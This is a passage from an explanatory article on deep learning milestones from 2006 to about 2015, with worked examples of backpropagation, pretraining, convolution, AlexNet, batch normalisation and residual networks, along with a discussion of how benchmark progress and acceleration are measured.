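# Deep learning milestones from 2006 to 2022 and how the pace of breakthroughs has been measured

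## What a neural network is, and what it means to measure progress

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. These networks use data to learn which features of an image or a sentence matter, whereas older programs relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Deep learning was a minority method in 2006, but by 2022 it was the basis of systems that recognise images, beat champions at the board game Go, write text and predict the shapes of proteins. From 2013 onwards, researchers also tried to work out how fast the field was advancing and whether it was speeding up. Their answers have differed, partly because they measured progress in different ways.

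### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of a small part called a unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The units form layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before it. The last layer gives the answer, and the layers between it and the input are called hidden layers.

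Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A common choice today is the rectified linear function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An older choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output, and feed it the numbers 1 and 2.

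- Unit A has weights 0.5 and 0.25. Its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the rectified linear function leaves that at 1.
- Unit B has weights 1 and −1. Its total is 1 − 2 = −1, which becomes 0.
- The output gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 3, so it comes to 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2.

The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This one has six. (Real networks also add an adjustable constant to each sum.)

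Now suppose the right answer was 3. Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. Here we can use the squared error, which is (2 − 3)² = 1. For sorting images into categories, *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) used minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The loss is then about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

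Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, it computes how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases; the list of these rates is the gradient. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Glorot and Bengio write the rule as θ ← θ − εg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and ε is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

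Backpropagation computes g efficiently by working backwards from the output. In the example, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 as the output rises. The weight from A to the output multiplies a value of 1, so its rate is −2 × 1 = −2. A's value reaches the output through a weight of 2, so its rate is −2 × 2 = −4. A's two weights multiply the inputs 1 and 2, so their rates are −4 and −8. Unit B's output is zero and it is on the flat part of its function, so the three weights attached to it have a rate of zero and don't change. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight of 2 becomes 2.02, 0.5 becomes 0.54 and 0.25 becomes 0.33. When the network runs again, A gives 1.2, the output is 2.424, and the loss drops from 1 to about 0.33. Training repeats this step on many different examples.

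A network with enough parameters can fit its training examples but still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore hold some data back from training. Glorot and Bengio split MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, into 50,000 for training, 10,000 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 10,000 for the final score.

The largest networks they tried had five hidden layers of a thousand units each, or about 4.8 million parameters when the input was MNIST digits. Each update used ten images. Passing an image forward takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. A run of five million updates therefore has a training compute, or total number of arithmetic operations, of roughly 10^15.

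The recipe allows any number of layers, yet before 2006 most researchers stopped at one or two hidden ones. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, reports that deeper networks consistently did worse, apart from convolutional networks, a special design used mainly for images. This was surprising because a network with an extra layer can represent anything the smaller network can. One suspected cause was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the non-linear function at every layer, and the slope of the sigmoid is never more than a quarter, so the slopes of five layers shrink the signal at least a thousandfold unless large weights compensate. The layers nearest the input then get almost no correction, which *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes as an important constraint on training deep networks. Another suspected cause was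 the local minimum, a setting of the parameters from which every small step raises the loss although a better setting exists elsewhere. Most researchers preferred methods without that risk. One was the support vector machine, which scores a new example by its similarity to stored training examples and whose loss has no such minima. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe the most popular approach of the time as designing clever features by hand and feeding them to a standard learner of this kind. Theory also gave some support to shallow networks, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function, though the theorems don't specify how many units are needed.

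The evidence supports little more than the claim that deep networks were thought hard to train. Much of this history comes from Yoshua Bengio, a leading advocate of deep networks, who notes that many of the failures went unreported. Not all of the suspected causes have held up, either. Glorot and Bengio did see gradients shrink towards the input at the start of training, but the pattern reversed very quickly once learning was under way. In a 2016 Scientific American article, *Springtime for AI*, Bengio called the trouble with local minima a myth, at least for large networks. Some deep networks were also trained successfully. In 1971, for example, the Soviet mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko described an eight-layer network, of a rather different kind, that he had trained one layer at a time.

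### Benchmarks and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. On the MNIST test images, for example, the score is the share of digits a system identifies correctly. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. After that, its curve stays flat regardless of how much progress the field makes.

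In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and put 29 of them in their two most saturated bands. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best systems with the gap that chance might produce on a test of that size. The count of 29 deserves some caution because they estimated the effect of chance using the square root of the number of questions, so that very large tests would not dominate. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If the best system scores 95% on it and the fifth-best 93%, their saturation index is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, just inside the "high" band. With the real number of questions, a two-point gap is far larger than chance would produce, and the index is practically zero. When they used the real number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking changed little,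 but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems score about the same but well below the maximum. Scores clustered at 98% may mean that the task is solved, while scores clustered at 40% mean that current systems are stuck or that the test is too noisy to tell them apart. In a stagnant case, a new method may raise scores again. The index measures only how close the scores are, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

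Another way to follow a field is to list its milestones, which come in two kinds. An architecture milestone is a new network design or training method that later systems build on. A capability milestone is the first time a system does a stated task at a stated level. Glorot and Bengio's 2010 paper proposed a rule for choosing a network's random starting weights from the sizes of its layers. Many later systems used the rule, but the paper did not introduce the first system to do any particular task, so it is only an architecture milestone. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached a capability milestone when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but later learning systems used little of its design. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was a milestone of both kinds.

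Both kinds are hard to count. Nobody can be sure that an architecture is a milestone until others have built on it, so lists of architecture milestones tend to have few entries for the most recent years. The date of a capability milestone depends on how the milestone is worded. In chess, computers beat a grandmaster years before they beat the world champion, and a list that includes both events will show twice as much progress as a list that includes one.

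### Level, pace and acceleration

Suppose the best system each year, over five years, answers 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64 out of 100 questions correctly. The level in year 5 is 64. The pace is the gain from one year to the next, which is 9, 11, 13 and then 15 questions. Acceleration is a rise in the pace, which here increases by two questions each year.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. Yearly scores of 20, 36, 52, 68 and 84 show no acceleration because the gain is always 16 points, even though that is more than the other series gains in any year.

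Now rewrite the accelerating series in other units. Every column of scores below ranks the five systems in the same order.

| Year | Score | Gain | Score squared | Gain | Square root of score | Gain | Logarithm of score (base 2) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | 256 | | 4 | | 4.00 | |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 625 | 369 | 5 | 1 | 4.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 36 | 11 | 1,296 | 671 | 6 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.53 |
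| 4 | 49 | 13 | 2,401 | 1,105 | 7 | 1 | 5.61 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 64 | 15 | 4,096 | 1,695 | 8 | 1 | 6.00 | 0.39 |

For the same set of systems, the plain scores in the second column accelerate, their square roots rise steadily (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), and their logarithms rise more and more slowly. Squaring the scores makes the acceleration look much steeper.

Whether one column is the right one depends on the kind of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by what one can do to their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere. The only conversion it allows is x′ = ax + b with a positive a, such as multiplying Celsius by 1.8 and adding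 32 to get Fahrenheit. Stevens argued that if the squared values would serve just as well, the scale is not an interval scale. He reserved logarithms for ratio scales, such as length, which also have a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30.

Measuring acceleration requires at least an interval scale, on which equal steps stay equal when the units change. For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit, and both sets are evenly spaced. In general, subtracting one year's score from the next cancels the constant b, and a multiplies every gain equally, so a rising pace still rises after the conversion. An ordinal scale can't show whether progress is speeding up, because all the columns of the table are equally valid.

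A benchmark score is a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, but as a measure of ability it may be little better than ordinal, since nothing guarantees that going from 16 to 25 takes the same improvement as going from 55 to 64. If a test has many questions of middling difficulty, a steadily improving system's score will rise fastest in the middle of the range and appear to accelerate as it approaches the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about questionnaires where people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. So even when the number of correct answers accelerates, the claim that ability is accelerating needs a further argument about how score gains correspond to gains in ability.

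AI companies have written such claims into their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a threshold from Anthropic that refers to double the rate of progress the company would expect without AI's own contribution to the research, and one from Google DeepMind that refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A doubled pace is a ratio between two gains. Converting scores linearly, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves that ratio unchanged, but squaring them or taking logarithms changes it. Between the first gain and the last in the table, the pace rises 1.7-fold in plain scores and 4.6-fold in squared scores, but falls by two fifths in logarithms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes benchmark scores as imperfect measures but the only workable basis for an objective figure. The lack of an alternative is one reason a dispute over single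 scales of AI capability developed in 2025 and 2026.

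## 2006 to 2011: Training deep networks becomes practical

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two colleagues found a way around the difficulty of training deep networks from random weights. They trained the layers one at a time, mostly without labels, and then adjusted the whole network. An initial round of training like this is now called pretraining. The method brought many researchers back to deep networks, but within about five years faster chips, better starting weights and a simpler kind of unit had made it unnecessary for most tasks with plenty of labelled data.

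### Training one layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) built a deep belief network out of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent features of the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, and units within a layer don't connect to each other.

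These units are either on (1) or off (0), and chance plays a part in which. Hidden unit j switches on with probability

p(h_j = 1) = sigmoid(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij).

Here v_i is the state of pixel i, w_ij is the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j, and b_j is an adjustable constant. A total input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an input of 2 gives 0.88. The same formula with the pixels and hidden units swapped gives the probability for each pixel.

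The aim of training is a machine that tends to generate images like the real ones. A procedure called contrastive divergence does this approximately:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and sample the hidden units.
2. Use those hidden units to produce a new set of pixels, the reconstruction.
3. Sample the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by ε(⟨v_i h_j⟩data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩recon), where ε is the learning rate and the brackets are the share of cases in which both units are on.

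Suppose a pixel and a feature are on together in 70% of the images but in only 50% of the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.02. The exact version of the rule takes far longer because it goes back and forth between the layers until the statistics settle.

A deep belief network is a stack of these machines. For handwritten digits, Hinton and his colleagues built one with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.7 million weights. They trained the first machine on the pixels, froze its weights and passed every image through it. The activities of its 500 hidden units served as the data for the second machine, whose hidden units supplied the data for the third. They added labels only at this last stage, as ten extra visible units, one for each digit. To classify a new image, they tried each of the ten label units and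 chose the one that best fitted the activities of the second hidden layer.

After this first phase, which took a few hours per layer, the network got 2.49% of the test digits wrong. A much slower phase of fine-tuning, in which all the layers changed together, brought that down to 1.25% after about a week of training in total. The published comparison with other methods looks like this:

| Use of image structure | Method | Test error |
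|---|---|---|
| None | Deep belief network | 1.25% |
| None | Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| None | Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 1.51% |
| None | Backpropagation, one hidden layer | 1.53% |
| None | Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar training image) | 2.8% to 4.4% |
| Pixel layout | Convolutional network | 0.95% |
| Pixel layout and distorted extra images | Support vector machine | 0.56% |
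| Pixel layout and distorted extra images | Convolutional network | 0.4% |

The first five methods ignore the layout of the pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect their performance. The deep belief network had the lowest error of the five, but it misclassified only 15 fewer digits in 10,000 than the support vector machine. When Hinton and colleagues trained their network for another six weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, so the lead was not much bigger than the noise. Methods that used the layout of the pixels already had much lower error rates.

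A better argument for pretraining came from a different task. Also in 2006, Hinton's group trained a network to compress images of curves into six numbers through a series of shrinking layers, then rebuild the images from those numbers. The copies were almost perfect with pretraining, but without it the network always produced the average of all the training images, however long it trained. The group also found that ordinary backpropagation could fine-tune a pretrained network on the digits, with an error of 1.2%.

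Pretraining may have helped partly because images carry far more information than labels. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so learning to generate images constrains many more weights than learning to name them. But some of the benefit came from building the network up in stages. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues found that even training the layers one at a time with labels worked better than training the whole network from random weights. Later experiments, which Glorot and Bengio summarise, suggested that pretraining starts the network in a region from which gradient descent reaches solutions that work better on new examples. The advantage persisted even with very large training sets, so pretraining did more than reduce overfitting on small ones.

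### Graphics chips and plain backpropagation

Deep belief networks were slow to train, and most had fewer than four million parameters. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained them on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. Such chips suit neural networks well because most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

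The difficulty was moving data on and off the graphics card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card permanently and sent it the training examples in large batches. Their programs for fully connected machines ran 12 to 72 times faster than on an ordinary processor. For a machine with 45 million parameters, processing a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train, when it would otherwise have needed several weeks.

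The following year, the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of graphics card to test whether pretraining was needed. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they trained networks of two to nine hidden layers with plain backpropagation from random weights. Before each pass through the data, they rotated, stretched and warped every training digit so that the network rarely saw the same image twice. Their best network, with five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%). Training it took 114.5 hours. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months.

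That 0.35% shouldn't be compared with the deep belief network's 1.25%, because distorting the images adds knowledge of what digits look like. A fair comparison is with a convolutional network at 0.40% and another, with pretraining, at 0.39%. In 2003, distorted images had already cut the error of a small network, with one hidden layer of 800 units, from 1.53% to 0.70%. Going from 0.70% to 0.35% took more units, more layers and far more computing.

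Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment does show that deep networks could learn by the old method, given enough time. Even the network with nine hidden layers trained successfully, though its 0.44% error rate was worse than the result with five, so adding layers beyond a certain point did not help here. In 2011 the group reached 0.31% by combining several networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*). By then results differed by only a handful of digits, many of them ambiguous to a human reader, and MNIST was close to saturation.

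### Better starting weights and a simpler unit

Other researchers studied why training from random weights went wrong. Glorot and Bengio found that in networks of sigmoid units, the last hidden layer soon got stuck with outputs near zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat and passes back hardly any correction. Networks with four hidden layers eventually escaped this state, but those with five never did.

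Glorot and Bengio's remedy was to choose starting weights that keep signals at a constant strength. If a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, and its weights have variance V (a measure of their spread), then near the start of training it multiplies the variance of the forward signal by n_in × V and that of the backward error by n_out × V. Ideally both products would be 1, but this is impossible when n_in and n_out differ, so they settled on V = 2/(n_in + n_out). For layers of equal size, the usual rule at the time made each product only 1/3, which shrinks the variance 243-fold over five layers.

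For layers of 1,000 units, the change means drawing the weights from between −0.055 and 0.055 instead of −0.032 and 0.032. They tested this on networks with five hidden layers whose units used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but with outputs between −1 and 1. The error fell from 27.15% to 15.60% on generated pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST.

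The rectified linear function, max(0, x), dealt with the flat slopes more directly. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so an active unit passes the error signal back without shrinking it. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at it through research on pretraining. They imagined replacing each on-off unit with infinitely many copies that share its weights but are progressively harder to switch on. The expected number of copies that are on is very nearly log(1 + e^x). This smooth curve is close to max(0, x), and max(0, x) takes much less computation.

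They tried the new units on NORB, a collection of images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. With one hidden layer and no pretraining, rectified units had an error of 17.8% and on-off units 23.0%. Pretraining lowered the on-off units' error only to 18.7%, so changing the unit reduced error more than pretraining did. Pretraining still helped the rectified units, and with two hidden layers it cut their error from 17.6% to 15.2%.

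Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, then compared the two kinds of unit across four image collections:

| Collection | Training images | Rectified, pretrained | Rectified, not pretrained | Hyperbolic tangent, pretrained | Hyperbolic tangent, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
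| NORB (toys) | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 82 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

With rectified units, pretraining gave a small gain on the two smaller datasets and none on the two larger ones. It still helped when labels were scarce. When Glorot and colleagues predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews from 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled examples, the typical error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at best 0.833 without it. Pretraining later returned in another form for text, where unlabelled data is almost unlimited.

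### Speech recognition

Deep networks had their first large practical success in speech recognition. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the two main parts of the recognisers of the time. A hidden Markov model represented how sounds follow one another in time, and a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell curves, scored how well each possible sound fitted a short slice of audio. The new systems kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network.

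In 2009 researchers in Toronto tested a deep belief network on TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences. Its error rate on individual speech sounds was 23.0%, lower than that of the other methods they compared. The larger improvement came in 2011, when Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the mixture model with a deep network and cut the share of wrong words on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

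Pretraining soon became unnecessary in speech recognition too. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (2013) describes very deep networks of rectified linear units trained from random weights on a large-vocabulary task. They made fewer word errors than networks of the same shape with sigmoid units.

### The dispute over 2006

It may seem odd to begin the history of deep learning with the technique of 2006, since it became obsolete so quickly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked with Cireşan on the digit networks, has long argued that the history starts much earlier. Ivakhnenko's eight-layer network dates from 1971. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in 1991, and around the same time Schmidhuber pretrained a stack of networks without labels, one level at a time. The 2006 comparison table also gives his view some support, since a convolutional network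 trained by backpropagation in the 1990s already had a lower error on digits than the deep belief network.

Defenders of the 2006 date usually reply that it marks the revival of interest in deep networks, not their invention. Glorot and colleagues called the deep belief network a breakthrough in the same paper that showed how to train deep networks without pretraining. Much of the work that replaced pretraining also grew out of research on it. Raina's group turned to graphics cards to train deep belief networks, Glorot and Bengio were investigating why pretraining beat random initial weights, and Nair and Hinton arrived at rectified units by modifying a Boltzmann machine.

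Schmidhuber is right about priority and the reply is right about influence, though that influence is easy to overstate. Cireşan and colleagues note that others had run neural networks on graphics chips by 2005, and Nair and Hinton credit a 2009 study of convolutional networks with testing max(0, x) before they did. Faster chips would probably have brought deep networks back before long even without the Boltzmann machine. The year 2006 is a good date for when a research community formed around deep networks, but not for a first capability, and a count of breakthroughs that begins there will make the field look as if it started from nothing.

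### The making of ImageNet

With MNIST nearly solved, researchers needed a harder test of image recognition. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton and later at Stanford, began building one in 2007. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, so that a dog breed sits below "dog", which sits below "mammal". For each noun, they collected candidate pictures from web search engines, translating the queries into other languages to find more. They paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture showed the object. Several people judged each picture, and the team asked for more votes in categories where people tended to disagree.

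The team published a first version of ImageNet in 2009, and it eventually grew to about 15 million labelled images in some 22,000 categories. Networks of the time did poorly even on a much simplified version. Glorot and Bengio shrank the pictures to 37 by 37 grey pixels and sorted them into ten broad groups, such as birds, vehicles and furniture. Their networks with five hidden layers misclassified 68% to 71% of the test images, compared with 90% for guessing.

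The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images, 20 times as many as MNIST. With that many labeled images, there was little reason to pretrain. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. It learned directly from the labeled images, using rectified units and two graphics cards.

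## 2012 to 2015: Convolutional networks and image recognition

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, a design that was more than twenty years old. Within three years, deeper convolutional networks had cut the winning error rate from 16.4% to 3.57%. That is lower than the often-quoted error rate for humans, though the human figure comes from one person.

### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

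In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same weights to different patches. The shared weights are called a filter, and the grid of outputs they produce is called a feature map.

A 2-by-2 filter with weights of −1 in its left column and 1 in its right column can detect a vertical edge anywhere in an image. Suppose a 5-by-5-pixel image is dark on the left and bright on the right, so that every row is 0 0 0 1 1. The weighted sum is 0 on a patch that is all dark or all bright, and −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 on a patch that straddles the edge. Sliding the filter over the whole image gives a 4-by-4 map in which every row is 0 0 2 0. The filter uses the same four weights at every position, whereas a fully connected layer from 25 pixels to 16 units would need 400 weights and would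 have to learn about edges separately at each position.

Max-pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so each pooled row is 0 2. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, each row of the feature map becomes 0 0 0 2, but the pooled rows are still 0 2. If it moves one pixel to the left, the pooled rows become 2 0. Pooling therefore makes the network tolerate some small shifts, but not all.

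Training sets the weights of a convolutional network's filters. Filters in later layers combine all the feature maps from the previous layer, so they can respond to corners, textures and eventually parts of objects.

Kunihiko Fukushima described a convolutional network, the neocognitron, in 1980 and trained it without labels. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. AlexNet is essentially LeCun's design on a much larger scale.

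### AlexNet layer by layer

Krizhevsky and colleagues built AlexNet from five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
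| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The third number in each filter size is the number of maps the filter reads. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue values of the image. That layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, which gives 55 positions in each direction. The paper gives the input as 224 pixels wide, but 55 positions require a width of 227. Max-pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. The last layer turns its 1,000 totals into probabilities, one for each category.

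The network has about 60 million parameters, 96% of them in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers have few parameters because they reuse the same weights across positions. A fully connected first layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 44 billion weights instead of 35,000. Although the convolutional layers are small, removing any one of the middle ones raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points.

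AlexNet was too big for one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s with 3 gigabytes of memory each, putting half of every layer's filters on each card. To save time, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Each filter in layer 2, for example, took input only from the 48 first-layer maps on its own card, not from all 96. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour, while those on the other were mostly insensitive to it.

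Overfitting was the main danger because the training labels, at about 10 bits each, provided only some 12 million bits to constrain 60 million parameters. One remedy was data augmentation. The team trained on random 224-by-224 patches of 256-pixel-wide images, along with their mirror images, and slightly altered the colours each time.

The other remedy was dropout, a recent invention of Hinton's group. Each time the network processes a training image, dropout sets each unit's output in a layer to zero with probability 0.5. A unit can't rely on any particular other unit, so it has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. At test time all the units are on, and the network halves their outputs to compensate. Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout only in layers 6 and 7, which hold about nine tenths of the weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

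Training took five to six days and went through the images 90 times. Each time, an image required about 1.4 billion operations in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass, so the full training run took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. That is about 500 times as many as Glorot and Bengio's long digit-recognition run two years earlier.

### Why sources give both 15.3% and 16.4%

The ImageNet contest used top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among a system's five best guesses. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error to 16.4%. The team then added two networks first trained on all of ImageNet, not only the contest images, and the seven together reached 15.3%.

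Krizhevsky and colleagues give an error rate of 15.3% in their abstract. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists 16.4% in its main table and notes that the 15.3% result used extra training data. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. That team trained only on the contest's own images, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison. It used hand-designed features summarised as Fisher vectors, which record how the features in one image differ from those in a typical image.

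### Going deeper

In 2013, the vast majority of teams used convolutional networks, and the winner, Clarifai, had an error rate of 11.7%. The leading entries in 2014 were much deeper than AlexNet.

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford kept the classic design and added layers. Their networks, known as VGG after their research group, use 3-by-3 filters throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7-by-7 patch as one layer of 7-by-7 filters, but they apply the non-linear function three times instead of once and have fewer weights (27C² instead of 49C², if each layer takes in and puts out C maps). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports that, under one training procedure, going from 11 layers to 16 cut the top-5 error from 10.4% to 8.8%, but with 19 layers it was 9.0%. To keep the deeper networks from stalling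 in training, Simonyan and Zisserman copied seven layers from a trained 11-layer network. They later found that Glorot and Bengio's rule for starting weights made this unnecessary. A VGG network had up to 144 million parameters and took two to three weeks to train on four graphics cards. Seven of the networks combined came second in the 2014 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 7.3%.

GoogLeNet won that year with an error rate of 6.67%. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it mostly from "Inception" modules, which they described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). Each module applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters in parallel, along with pooling, and stacks the resulting maps. To save computation, 1 × 1 filters first reduce the number of maps. In the first module, for example, applying 32 filters of 5 × 5 directly to 192 maps would need 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 maps to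 16 beforehand brings the total to 15,872. GoogLeNet also averages each final map into a single number instead of using large fully connected layers like AlexNet's. It has 22 layers but only about 7 million parameters.

GoogLeNet's contest score slightly overstates the network's accuracy. A single network given one crop of each image had an error of 10.07%. Szegedy and colleagues reached 6.67% by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, which took 1,008 times as much computation.

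### Batch normalisation

Deep networks still needed small learning rates and careful starting weights, because a change in one layer alters the inputs of every layer after it. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, dealt with this by rescaling each unit's total over the batch of images in one training step:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the total x over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, so the network can undo the rescaling where that helps. If a unit's totals for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the unit's incoming weights grow tenfold and the totals become 20, 40, 60 and 80, the normalised values stay the same. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics,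 so the result for one image no longer depends on the others in the batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on a variant of GoogLeNet that needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on its first guess. Adding batch normalisation alone reduced this to 13.3 million steps. Also using a learning rate five times higher and making several other adjustments reduced it to 2.1 million. The original network could not be trained at that learning rate. Six normalised networks combined had a top-5 test error of 4.82%.

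Batch normalisation worked, but later evidence weakened the original explanation for it. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it helped by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) describes an experiment that added noise after the normalisation, making the distributions less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained better. Normalised networks had a smoother loss, meaning that the gradient changes less abruptly from one step to the next, so larger steps are safe. Other ways of normalising had the same effect.

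### Residual networks

With batch normalisation, very deep networks could at least start to learn. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, then found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse. They compared networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without skip connections, by how often the first guess was wrong on the validation images:

| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
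|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Overfitting can't explain the results in the plain column, because the 34-layer network also had a higher error than the shallower one on the training images. It could have matched the shallower network if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

A skip connection makes that solution easy to find. It carries the input x of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the output:

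y = F(x) + x.

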